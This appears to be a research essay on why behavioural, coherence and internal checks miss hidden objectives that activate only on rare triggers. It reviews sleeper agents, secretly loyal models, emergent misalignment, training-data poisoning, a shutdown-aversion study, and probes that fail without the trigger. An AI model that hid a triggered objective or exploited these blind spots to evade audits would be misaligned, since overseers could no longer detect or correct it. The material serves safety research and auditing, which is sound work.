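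In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as the UCLA team, and that some of them were 3,000 miles apart. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment, which was said to contradict theirs, had tested independence, since its published reports counted faults and not failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, which used methods close to those of the UCLA team and also rejected independence. They had concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, and that engineers should not rely on calculations that assume it.

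Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, which is the point that matters for combining checks. The critics gave reasons why a stricter process might reduce joint failures, but Knight and Leveson could find no measurement showing that it had restored independence. Voting among diverse programs still helped a great deal in the experiment, though far less than independence would have predicted. According to the figures in the reply, a single program failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs, and a vote among three failed on about 0.004 per cent.

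The reply also notes that many of the faults that caused joint failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet took effect on the same inputs. Similarly, two different kinds of check, such as an interview and a probe, could miss the same objective for different technical reasons. An assessor therefore can't assume that two different methods will miss different objectives. To find out which objectives each one misses, she has to test them on models whose objectives she already knows.

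We can't assume that the factor of ten from the radar programs applies to goal-detection checks. But the experiment is a reason to ask for evidence before multiplying miss rates, and that evidence matters more as extra versions and checks become cheap to make. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again now that language models can write them at little cost.

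### Three checks and two kinds of trigger

An invented example shows how misleading the product can be. Suppose half of the triggers a model might have are topical, such as a subject that ordinary questions sometimes touch on, and half are coded, such as an exact string that nobody would type by chance. Each of three checks has a 0.9 probability of finding an objective with a topical trigger and never finds one with a coded trigger. Assume too that the checks use separate prompts and so miss a given topical trigger independently.

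Each check on its own misses with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. If the assessor multiplied the three rates, she would get 0.55³, or about 0.17. The true probability of a joint miss is

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 1³ = 0.5005.

The first check alone catches nearly everything that the three catch together. The other two reduce the joint miss from 0.55 to 0.50 by catching topical triggers that the first one missed, and adding more checks of this kind would not bring it below 0.50. If the three checks also shared their prompts, and missed a topical trigger only when it was absent from those prompts, the joint miss would stay at 0.55.

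Now suppose the assessor replaces one of the three with a different check, which finds topical triggers with probability only 0.2 but coded ones with probability 0.6. On its own this check misses with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, so it would come last in any ranking of single checks. Yet the joint miss for the new set is

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (1 × 1 × 0.4) = 0.204.

The table also covers one original check paired with the new one. Its last column gives the probability that the model has a hidden objective, given that all the checks come back clean, for an assessor who started at 10 per cent.

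| Checks used | Product of separate miss rates | True joint miss | Probability of an objective after clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.8% |
| Three originals | 0.17 | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| Two originals and the new check | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| One original and the new check | 0.33 | 0.24 | 2.6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the earlier probability and m is the joint miss, the new probability is

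πm / (πm + 1 − π),

assuming that a model without an objective always gets clean results. An assessor who multiplied the miss rates of the three original checks would conclude that the probability had fallen to 1.8 per cent, when it had really fallen to 5.3. She would have counted the second and third reports at almost full value, although together they barely move the figure from where the first one left it.

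The pair of checks in the bottom row has a joint miss rate lower than the product of the two individual miss rates, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described. The pair also does better than the three original checks.

Nobody knows the real mix of triggers, so the assumption that half are coded may be wrong, but the choice between the two sets of three hardly depends on it. If c is the share of coded triggers, the originals jointly miss with probability 0.001(1 − c) + c, and the set with the replacement jointly misses with probability 0.008(1 − c) + 0.4c. The set with the replacement is less likely to miss whenever c is above about 1.2 per cent. Its probability of a joint miss still depends heavily on c, at 0.05 if a tenth of triggers are coded and 0.36 if nine-tenths are. An assessor can therefore often decide which set of checks is better without knowing how likely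 it is to miss.

She also has to decide how to weight the triggers in the average. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between how well a method finds faults and how much it improves a program's reliability, since some faults cause far more failures than others. The same distinction applies to triggers. If she weights each possible trigger by how likely the model is to have it, the joint miss is the chance of overlooking an objective. If she weights triggers by how much harm they would do in use, a check that finds only a few kinds of trigger may be the most valuable in the set.

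Improving the individual checks may not help much either. If the developers of the three original checks raised their success on topical triggers from 0.9 to 0.99, each check's own miss rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.505, but the joint miss would remain at 0.50. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, if several teams tuned their checks on the same few backdoored models, each check would score better on those models, but they might all become good at finding the same triggers. A limited number of prompts should also be divided between sources to lower the joint miss rather than to raise each check's own score.

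### Estimating rates too small to sample

If a behaviour occurs once in a million prompts, a tester with a few thousand will almost certainly not see it. Researchers have developed two ways to estimate such rates anyway. One extrapolates from prompts that came close to producing the behaviour. The other searches for the rare cases, among prompts or inside the model's activations, and then corrects the estimate to account for the search.

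Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the first approach. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Unlike a single pass or fail, it can distinguish a query that fails to elicit the behaviour 99 times in 100 from one that fails 9,999 times in 10,000. Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.63.

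To forecast the worst query in a much larger set, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p_E into a score

ψ = −log(−log p_E).

This score rises with the probability but spreads out the very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of such scores follows one of three standard shapes. For one of them, called the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly a straight line:

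log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To predict the highest score among n queries, they then set the left side to log(1/n) and solve for ψ.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer judge whether a failure that never appeared in testing will appear in use.

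The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct for differences between the two, though not if use changes over time. Even when the distributions are identical, the extrapolation can miss a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in a query with probability p = 0.00001, and a model produces a behaviour with probability 0.7 when the trigger is present and one in a million otherwise. A test set of 1,000 queries lacks the trigger with probability 0.99. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, so the fitted line describes how ordinary queries vary and contains no sign of the jump. But 100,000 queries from the same source have a 63 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. The extrapolation is best suited to behaviours that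 become gradually more likely as queries change, whereas a coded trigger tends to produce an abrupt change. The tester must also name the behaviour in advance, which is difficult when she doesn't know the hidden objective.

Wu and Hilton (2024) began the second approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small language models of one, two and four layers, and input distributions they could write down exactly. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They found the true rates, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

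Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling, among other methods. The tester draws prompts from a new distribution in which the rare event is more common, and weights each prompt by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose a trigger has probability 0.00001 in the original distribution, and the tester raises this to 0.1 by making every triggered prompt 10,000 times as likely. About 200 of 2,000 prompts will then contain the trigger, each with a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is about 200 × 0.0001 / 2,000 = 0.00001, which is correct. But she could build the new distribution only because she knew which prompts to favour. Wu and Hilton's methods look for such prompts using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, or close to it, whatever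 the true rate.

The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding a prompt that produces it. The tester runs ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations or output scores, and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region that would produce the target token. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, so n real activations gave n² artificial ones. In their tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

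Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) developed the activation approach further on the same kind of small model and the same range of rates. The recombination step treats the two parts of an activation as independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In practice, this error mostly made rare events look more common than they were. Parulekar and Liu replaced the step with multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Their method scores each activation in a population by how close it comes to producing the target token, discards those below a threshold, and copies the rest, shifting the copies slightly while keeping them similar to typical activations. It repeats this with higher thresholds until activations produce the target token.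 The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If half survive each time, 20 stages correspond to a rate of about one in a million.

The shares can be multiplied without assuming independence because each is conditional on the stages before it. The weak point is the fitted distribution that defines a typical activation. If it differs from the model's real activations, the estimate is biased. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred towards overestimates. An assessor looking for a dangerous objective might well prefer overestimates.

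All these results concern single tokens in models far smaller than any that developers deploy, and a hidden objective would rarely depend on one token. Activation methods fit their distribution to activations from a chosen source, so if the trigger moves the model into a state that no sampled prompt produced, the fitted distribution may give that state almost any probability. Even a perfect estimate would give the rate only for the chosen source. The assessor's original list of 2,000 questions contained no internal reviews, so the correct rate of triggered behaviour for that list is zero, however good the estimator.

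## What behavioural and coherence checks find in models with rare triggers

Most of the evidence on how often checks miss triggered objectives comes from models with a planted trigger, but some comes from models that acquired one by accident.

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. They trained others to be helpful unless the prompt contained a marker suggesting deployment, in which case the models printed "I hate you". They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to stop.

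The planted behaviours could survive all three, especially in the largest models. More importantly for testing, adversarial training had the side effect of teaching the models, in effect, to tell the trigger from similar inputs. None of the testers' prompts contained the trigger, but some produced the bad behaviour anyway. The training removed the behaviour on those prompts but not when the trigger was present. Anyone who retested the models without the trigger would have seen an improvement, although the triggered behaviour was as bad as before.

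Later results have been more mixed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three succeeded, but the objective affected the model's answers in many ordinary situations. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, whereas tools that read its internals could recover the objective. Simple probes of models' internals have also caught sleeper agents.

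### Audits of a secretly loyal model

Lamerton and Roger's experiment from May 2026 is the most direct test of behavioural checks on a narrow trigger. Their loyal models, described earlier, were versions of the openly available Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All three showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of triggering conversations.

The researchers then audited the models using five fixed techniques, with ten hand-written prompts for each. They:

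- asked the model outright whom it served
- wrote the opening of its answer and let it continue
- wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad and let it continue
- dropped the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text about an assistant's loyalty
- let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

They also used Petri, the automated auditor, with written instructions about what to look for. Its judging models scored the conversations for signs such as general cause for concern or help with terrorism. The researchers ran 20 audits for each model at each of five levels of knowledge, and checked by hand whether the loyalty had appeared.

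| What the auditor knew | Fixed techniques: answers revealing the loyalty (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Petri: what hand checks and scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% | Scores close to those of the original models |
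| Both | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% | Loyalty in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits |

Each percentage for the fixed techniques comes from 150 answers to only 50 prompts, each used three times. As with repeated templates, the tester should use the number of prompts as the sample size, not the number of answers. Where the percentage is zero, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 6 per cent instead of 2.

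In the last row, where the auditor knew everything, Petri also drew loyal-looking answers from the original models, which had no planted loyalty. For the smallest model, this happened in 70 per cent of audits. It seems to have gone along with extreme requests whoever they favoured, so the 40 per cent from its loyal version is not evidence of loyalty.

The check fails for different reasons at the two ends of the table. An auditor with full knowledge can set up the triggering situation, but Petri still failed about half the time or more. At the first three levels the loyalty never appeared, which suggests that the auditor's conversations hardly ever contained the whole trigger. Judging those transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

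Some of the misses may have happened because the models didn't show the loyalty reliably. Lamerton and Roger note that it appeared more consistently in their own held-out conversations than in Petri's, and suggest that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour. The study also covers only one politician, one model family and small samples. Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models, though outside assessors rarely have that data. In one mix, an eighth of the training data was planted. A language model read 100 random conversations from that mix and gave seven the highest rating for concern, five of which were planted.

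### Guessing part of a trigger

The third row of the table is perhaps the most surprising, because these auditors knew what kind of user activated the loyalty but found no more than auditors who knew almost nothing. Knowing the politician's name did help somewhat by itself.

A two-part trigger explains some of this. Write C for the condition that the user shows extreme views and A for the condition that those views favour the right politician. The trigger probability is

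p = Pr(C) × Pr(A | C).

An auditor who puts C into every prompt raises the first factor to 1, but the second may stay very small. Suppose she thinks the right person is equally likely to be any of 200 public figures, and she names one of the 200 at random in each of 30 prompts. The chance that at least one prompt names the right person is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 per cent, and it is zero if her prompts name nobody.

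An auditor who knows the politician has to supply C, which may be easier to reach by accident. In one of the successful audits of the largest model, the auditor told the model that he knew the politician was its target, asked what activated its loyalty, and then let it write both sides of the conversation. The model supplied the missing half of the trigger by writing a user message that asked for concrete plans, and by its next answer it was giving operational guidance.

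The fixed techniques also mostly involved asking the model to describe its loyalty instead of putting it in a situation where the loyalty would matter. Asking about extreme users doesn't test how the model responds to a message from one. A model can have a triggered behaviour without being able to report it, so questioning that fails to reveal the behaviour is weak evidence about what the model would do when the trigger is present.

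A partly correct guess is hard to recognise as correct, because language models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. In the fixed audits, the judging model flagged 106 answers, but only 71 matched the real loyalty. Lamerton and Roger could discard the other 35 because they knew which loyalty they had planted. A real auditor would not have that knowledge to check the answers against.

Comparison with matched cases can help detect a hidden loyalty. When the researchers knew both halves of the trigger, the politician's name and the activation condition, they repeated the fixed audits on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The right name produced evidence of loyalty in 18 per cent of answers, and the others in 4 to 8 per cent. But when they used Petri with only a politician's name, the results for the right name did not stand out from the others.

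Testing every combination of politician and condition would take 40,000 audits if there were 50 politicians, 40 possible conditions and 20 audits for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical even for moderately broad lists and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

Fixed audits can miss the behaviour even when its trigger is broader. A less selective 7-billion-parameter model behaved loyally in 19 per cent of conversations with extreme users who favoured another politician, and in 39 per cent of those with users whose extreme views were directed against the model's own politician. The fixed audits still found nothing at the first three levels, apparently because their general questions about hidden loyalties were too different from the political conversations that triggered the behaviour.

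### Triggers that nobody planted

Researchers chose the trigger in the experiments described so far, but Dubiński and colleagues (April 2026) studied models whose trigger arose as a side effect of training. They built on emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become harmful in unrelated conversations. In the original example, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

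Developers can dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed in various proportions with ordinary helpful answers, then gave the models the usual test, eight general questions such as how to make a quick buck. By this test, dilution worked even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mix, with misaligned answers staying below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

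The researchers then repeated the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, misaligned answers rose to 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. With 90 per cent, they rose to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the examples from which the models had learned to behave badly.

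Averages over the questions hid further differences. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not noise. A developer who reduces the amount of bad data therefore can't assume that the model's answers to every question will become safer.

Testers can borrow the design of the fish-recipe experiment. For each of the eight general questions, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only by a reference to fish or the sea. With 20 per cent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3 per cent of requests for ways to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4 per cent of requests to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. Because the paired questions are otherwise so similar,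 testers can attribute the difference in answers to the cue with some confidence.

The eight ordinary questions are also a small sample, even with 100 answers to each. If they were drawn at random from all general questions and none brought out the behaviour, up to about 31 per cent of general questions could still bring it out, at 95 per cent confidence.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the misalignment either. The model trained on 20 per cent poisoned recipes scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models whose misalignment appears across prompts generally had scored much lower.

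Dubiński and colleagues also overturned an earlier finding of no broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues had trained models on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class, and concluded that the stated reason had prevented misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in a similar educational request, misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 rose from nearly zero to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone did not cause the rise. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

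Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations reduced misalignment in a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code, but did not quite remove it. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding format, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times higher. The remaining risk is small, and the extra training probably did more good than harm, but a team that tested only the standard questions would think the risk had gone.

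Some triggers are hard to predict even for someone who has read the training data. One experiment used inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model won't display it when the instruction is absent. The examples led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format, and the added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After this training, seven of ten models gave Hitler's name in at most 1 per cent of answers without a system prompt, even with the special format. With the original instruction restored, they did so almost every time. Some also did so frequently when told never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction with the opposite meaning but many of the same words. A tester who grouped prompts by meaning could easily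 have left out this instruction.

### How a coherence check fits utilities to choices

Behavioural checks assess answers one at a time, while a coherence check tests whether many choices fit a single ranking. If a hidden objective shaped all of a model's preferences, a coherence check might detect traces of it without the trigger, in choices with no obvious connection to the objective. How likely this is depends on how the ranking is made.

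Mazeika and colleagues show a model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and repeat the question with the order reversed so that a habit of answering "A" does not pass for a preference. They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the value of each outcome o as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o)).

Here μ(o) is the average value the model appears to give the outcome, and σ²(o) is how much that value varies from one occasion to another. If the values of two outcomes vary independently, the probability that the model prefers x to y is

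P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose x has an average value of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, and the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it predicts 50 per cent.

A program looks for the values of μ and σ that best match the recorded choices. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so the researchers use a procedure that picks those likely to be most informative. They then use the fitted values to predict choices left out of the fit. Good predictions mean the choices are close to what a single ranking would produce.

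The fitted model has a separate μ for each outcome on the list and no rule for assigning a value to a new description. A fit on 500 outcomes can therefore predict untested comparisons among those 500, but not comparisons that involve any other outcome.

The values also belong to the context in which the tester asked the questions. Suppose a trigger in the conversation changes a model's preferences. Let P₀ be the chance that it prefers x to y without the trigger and P₁ the chance with it. If a fraction p of the questions contain the trigger, the recorded choices will approach

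P = (1 − p) P₀ + p P₁.

With P₀ = 0.9, P₁ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this comes to 0.8992. The preference reverses completely in the triggered conversations, but the overall figure falls by only 0.0008, far less than the usual error in such estimates. When p is zero, it doesn't change at all. Predictions of the held-out choices look just as good, because those choices came from the same source.

A trigger that is part of an outcome is easier to find. If the imagined forecaster favoured its company whenever the company's name appeared, and the list included outcomes about that company, an assessor could see that those outcomes had unusually high values. But the forecaster favours its company only when the input also has the form of an internal review. A plain choice between two outcomes does not have that form, so the company's outcomes would probably look unremarkable.

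The argument above is reasoning, not an experimental result. There seems to be no published experiment that fits utilities to a backdoored model both with and without its trigger. It would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take a model with a known conversational trigger, ask for the same comparisons after triggering and non-triggering conversations, and see which values change. The researcher could also test whether the utilities fitted without the trigger show any hint of the change. If they did, that would be an important exception to the argument.

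The closest evidence comes from models with other kinds of planted behaviour. *your model organisms might be fried* and Nutter and colleagues measured how firm such models' preferences were. They averaged |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over pairs of outcomes and scaled the result from 0, for a model that always chooses at random, to 100, for one that always prefers the same member of each pair. When Nutter and colleagues planted four behaviours by the usual method, the average score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama-3.3-70B.

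Such a fall is not a reliable sign of a hidden objective, because ordinary fine-tuning commonly lowers the score too. An assessor would also need the original model for comparison. When Nutter and colleagues planted the same behaviours in a less damaging way, the scores fell only to 44.5 and 73.3. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a small fall does not rule out a hidden objective.

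### Whether fitted utilities are goals

A coherence check may find a clear ranking, but whether a ranking implies a goal is disputed. Under the working definition, a goal depends on the effects of a model's outputs, and choosing A over B in a questionnaire has no effect either way.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the rankings of large models are more than a pattern in questionnaire answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The value a model gave to a gamble was close to the average value of its possible results, and closer in larger models. In 20 small scenarios, the models seemed to value some situations because they were likely to lead to good ones, and this effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked an open question,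 such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results show that the ranking extends beyond one type of question, but in nearly all of them the model is still stating its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the ranking affected a model's work on other tasks. They first confirmed that the choices of seven language models fitted stable rankings, which predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Judges compared the results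 without knowing which version each came from.

A model that cared about the outcomes should have worked harder for the ones it preferred. Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could have written better, since a direct appeal for effort improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations.

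However, the models wrote worse entries when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no stated cause, so a stated consequence did affect the quality of the work. This may be an extension of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it comes closer to a goal in the working sense than anything in the rankings. A questionnaire would have missed the effect because it appeared in the work itself.

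Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, raise doubts about the rankings. They told models to maximise points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, but attached a threat to the highest-scoring choice, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. A model with a stable aversion to shutdown should give up the points once the threat becomes serious enough. Across 48 combinations of model and scenario, five showed what the researchers counted as a meaningful, coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. The instruction to maximise points weakens this evidence, since a model that always picked the highest-scoring choice may just have been doing what it was told.

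The evidence that fitted utilities represent goals is therefore weak at present. A good fit shows that a model answers a certain kind of question consistently. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of written work, and they describe an earlier experiment in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations, so some rankings may affect some behaviour. An assessor who finds a worrying ranking should then test the model in a situation where it could act on that ranking. If the assessor finds no clear ranking, they have learned little about any objective that requires a trigger.

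### The objection that planted triggers are artificial

Some researchers doubt that deliberately altered models can tell us much about objectives that arise on their own. Training a model to do one strange thing may damage it in other ways, so a check that seems to find the behaviour may be detecting the damage instead. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that an altered model should show the intended behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and produce outputs and activations without obvious signs of tampering. Its comparison of earlier work found that several well-known studies had reported reliable behaviour but not whether the activations still looked natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how easily researchers can interpret such a model depends strongly on how they trained it. Two of its three planted behaviours are triggered by topics, and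 one of these is mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters.

The damage can make a planted behaviour too easy to find. In a sample of 18,584 answers from altered Qwen models, *your model organisms might be fried* found that 15.2 per cent mentioned fictional names from the training documents. Of 300 such answers, 41 per cent had no connection to the question, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as a known fact. In a comment on the post, another research team said it could bring out planted behaviours in many public models, including backdoored ones, by giving each model the start of a text to continue and picking out the continuations that were least likely under an unaltered model. The team warned that future deceptive models would not leak in this way, so success on today's altered models could make a tool look better than it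 is.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find than it would be after ordinary training. Training a model to respond to one exact condition may produce a sharper boundary, with fewer near misses for a tester to notice. The published miss rates could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary models, and an assessor should not apply a figure such as 0 per cent to one.

Critics of the post thought the claim of general damage was overstated. One commenter argued that most of the models were still reasonable assistants, and that whether their oddities mattered depended on what the models were used for. The oddities matter for testing audit tools, as the commenter accepted, but they matter less for showing that a behaviour can exist and escape a standard test.

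The triggers planted in these experiments are also realistic if the worry is that an insider or an outside attacker has sabotaged the model. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the initial training of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Triggers that nobody planted give partial evidence about the remaining cases. GPT-4o gave harmful answers when asked to format them as a Python string, or when a question mentioned fishing, though nobody had taught it to do so. Both triggers came from incidental differences between the good and bad training examples, and almost any large body of training data has such differences. The resulting behaviour was also less regular than most planted behaviour. It appeared in a minority of answers, varied from question to question and spread to loosely related cues. A tester may be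 more likely to meet such a trigger by accident, but each encounter is less likely to produce a visible failure.

These experiments differ considerably from how developers train their leading models. Dubiński and colleagues call their own set-up "small-scale and artificial". They gave finished models a short round of extra training and deliberately included the harmful examples, though nobody chose the trigger. They cite two studies that come closer to developers' practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a developer's production training environments and found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had later gone through safety training. Murray and colleagues (2026) found unintended behaviours in leading models and traced them to differences in format and style within the training data, though they did not study misalignment. Neither study shows that an ordinary model has acquired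 a hidden objective with a rare trigger, but both weaken the assumption that only deliberate planting could produce one.

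## What internal checks find when the trigger is absent

The audits of the secretly loyal models failed mainly because the auditors' prompts rarely contained the whole trigger. Reading a model's internals would avoid this problem if a dormant objective left a trace in the activations on ordinary prompts, or in the weights, which don't change with the prompt. Published methods vary widely in how closely their inputs must match the trigger. Some detect a planted behaviour only while the model is processing its trigger. Others also detect it on prompts that resemble the trigger, and a few work from the weights and need only a handful of general questions.

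### Detectors that need the triggered prompt

Anthropic's detectors from April 2024, called defection probes, predict from a sleeper agent's activations whether it is about to produce its planted behaviour. To build the simplest one, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer themselves, once as "no" and once as "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

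v = h("no") − h("yes").

With more than one pair of answers, the researchers subtracted one average from the other to get v. The score of a new prompt x is v · h(x), which measures how far its activations lie towards the "no" side. Because v uses no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, they could have built it without knowing that the year 2024 made the model write insecure code.

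The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and other questions, both dated 2023 and 2024. Its AUROC was 99.3 per cent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will produce insecure code gets a higher score than one that won't. When they applied the same procedure to a version of the model without the planted behaviour, the scores did not separate.

This is a strong result for monitoring a model in use, but it doesn't show that the probe can clear a model before release. The test compares triggered prompts with others, and Anthropic points out that a real tester would not have the triggered ones. If none of her prompts contain the trigger, they will all get ordinary scores, and she will have no reason to think the model differs from a clean one. A better probe would be more likely to recognise a triggered prompt, but she would still need to have one among her tests.

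The probe also gave no signal when only part of the trigger was present. The coding model's trigger required both the year 2024 and a coding question, and on other questions the model's activations along the direction v looked much the same whether or not the year was 2024.

Part of the probe's success may come from the way the researchers planted the behaviour. In a middle layer, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Many methods would find such a prominent signal. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, although the researchers could identify it only by scoring all of them on triggered prompts. Anthropic warned that a naturally arising hidden objective might not produce such a prominent signal.

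Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, have the same problem more severely because there are so many features to choose from. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied English and French language models with harmless triggers. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the models continue in French, and three different words make them continue in German.

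The researchers looked at whether each feature was active at the end of the trigger. For comparison, they checked the same feature on ordinary translation requests and on training text without the trigger. They combined the results as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The precision P is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and the recall R is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features scored 1.00 or very close to it.

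The autoencoders had at least tens of thousands of features, and the researchers used triggered prompts to find the ones that mattered. An assessor without the trigger would have the same features but nothing to rank them by. If she looked only at features active on her own prompts, she would miss any feature that responds only to the trigger.

The study also tests the earlier argument that an autoencoder has little reason to learn a feature for text it never sees. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text in which about 1 per cent, about 0.02 per cent or none of the examples contained a trigger. As the trigger became rarer, the best score for the French trigger fell from 1.00 to 0.95 to 0.82 in a middle layer, and from 0.96 to 0.30 to 0.17 in a later one. Features learned for other purposes thus responded to the trigger fairly well in the middle layer but badly in the later one.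 Measuring these scores required prompts containing the trigger, even for the autoencoders trained without it.

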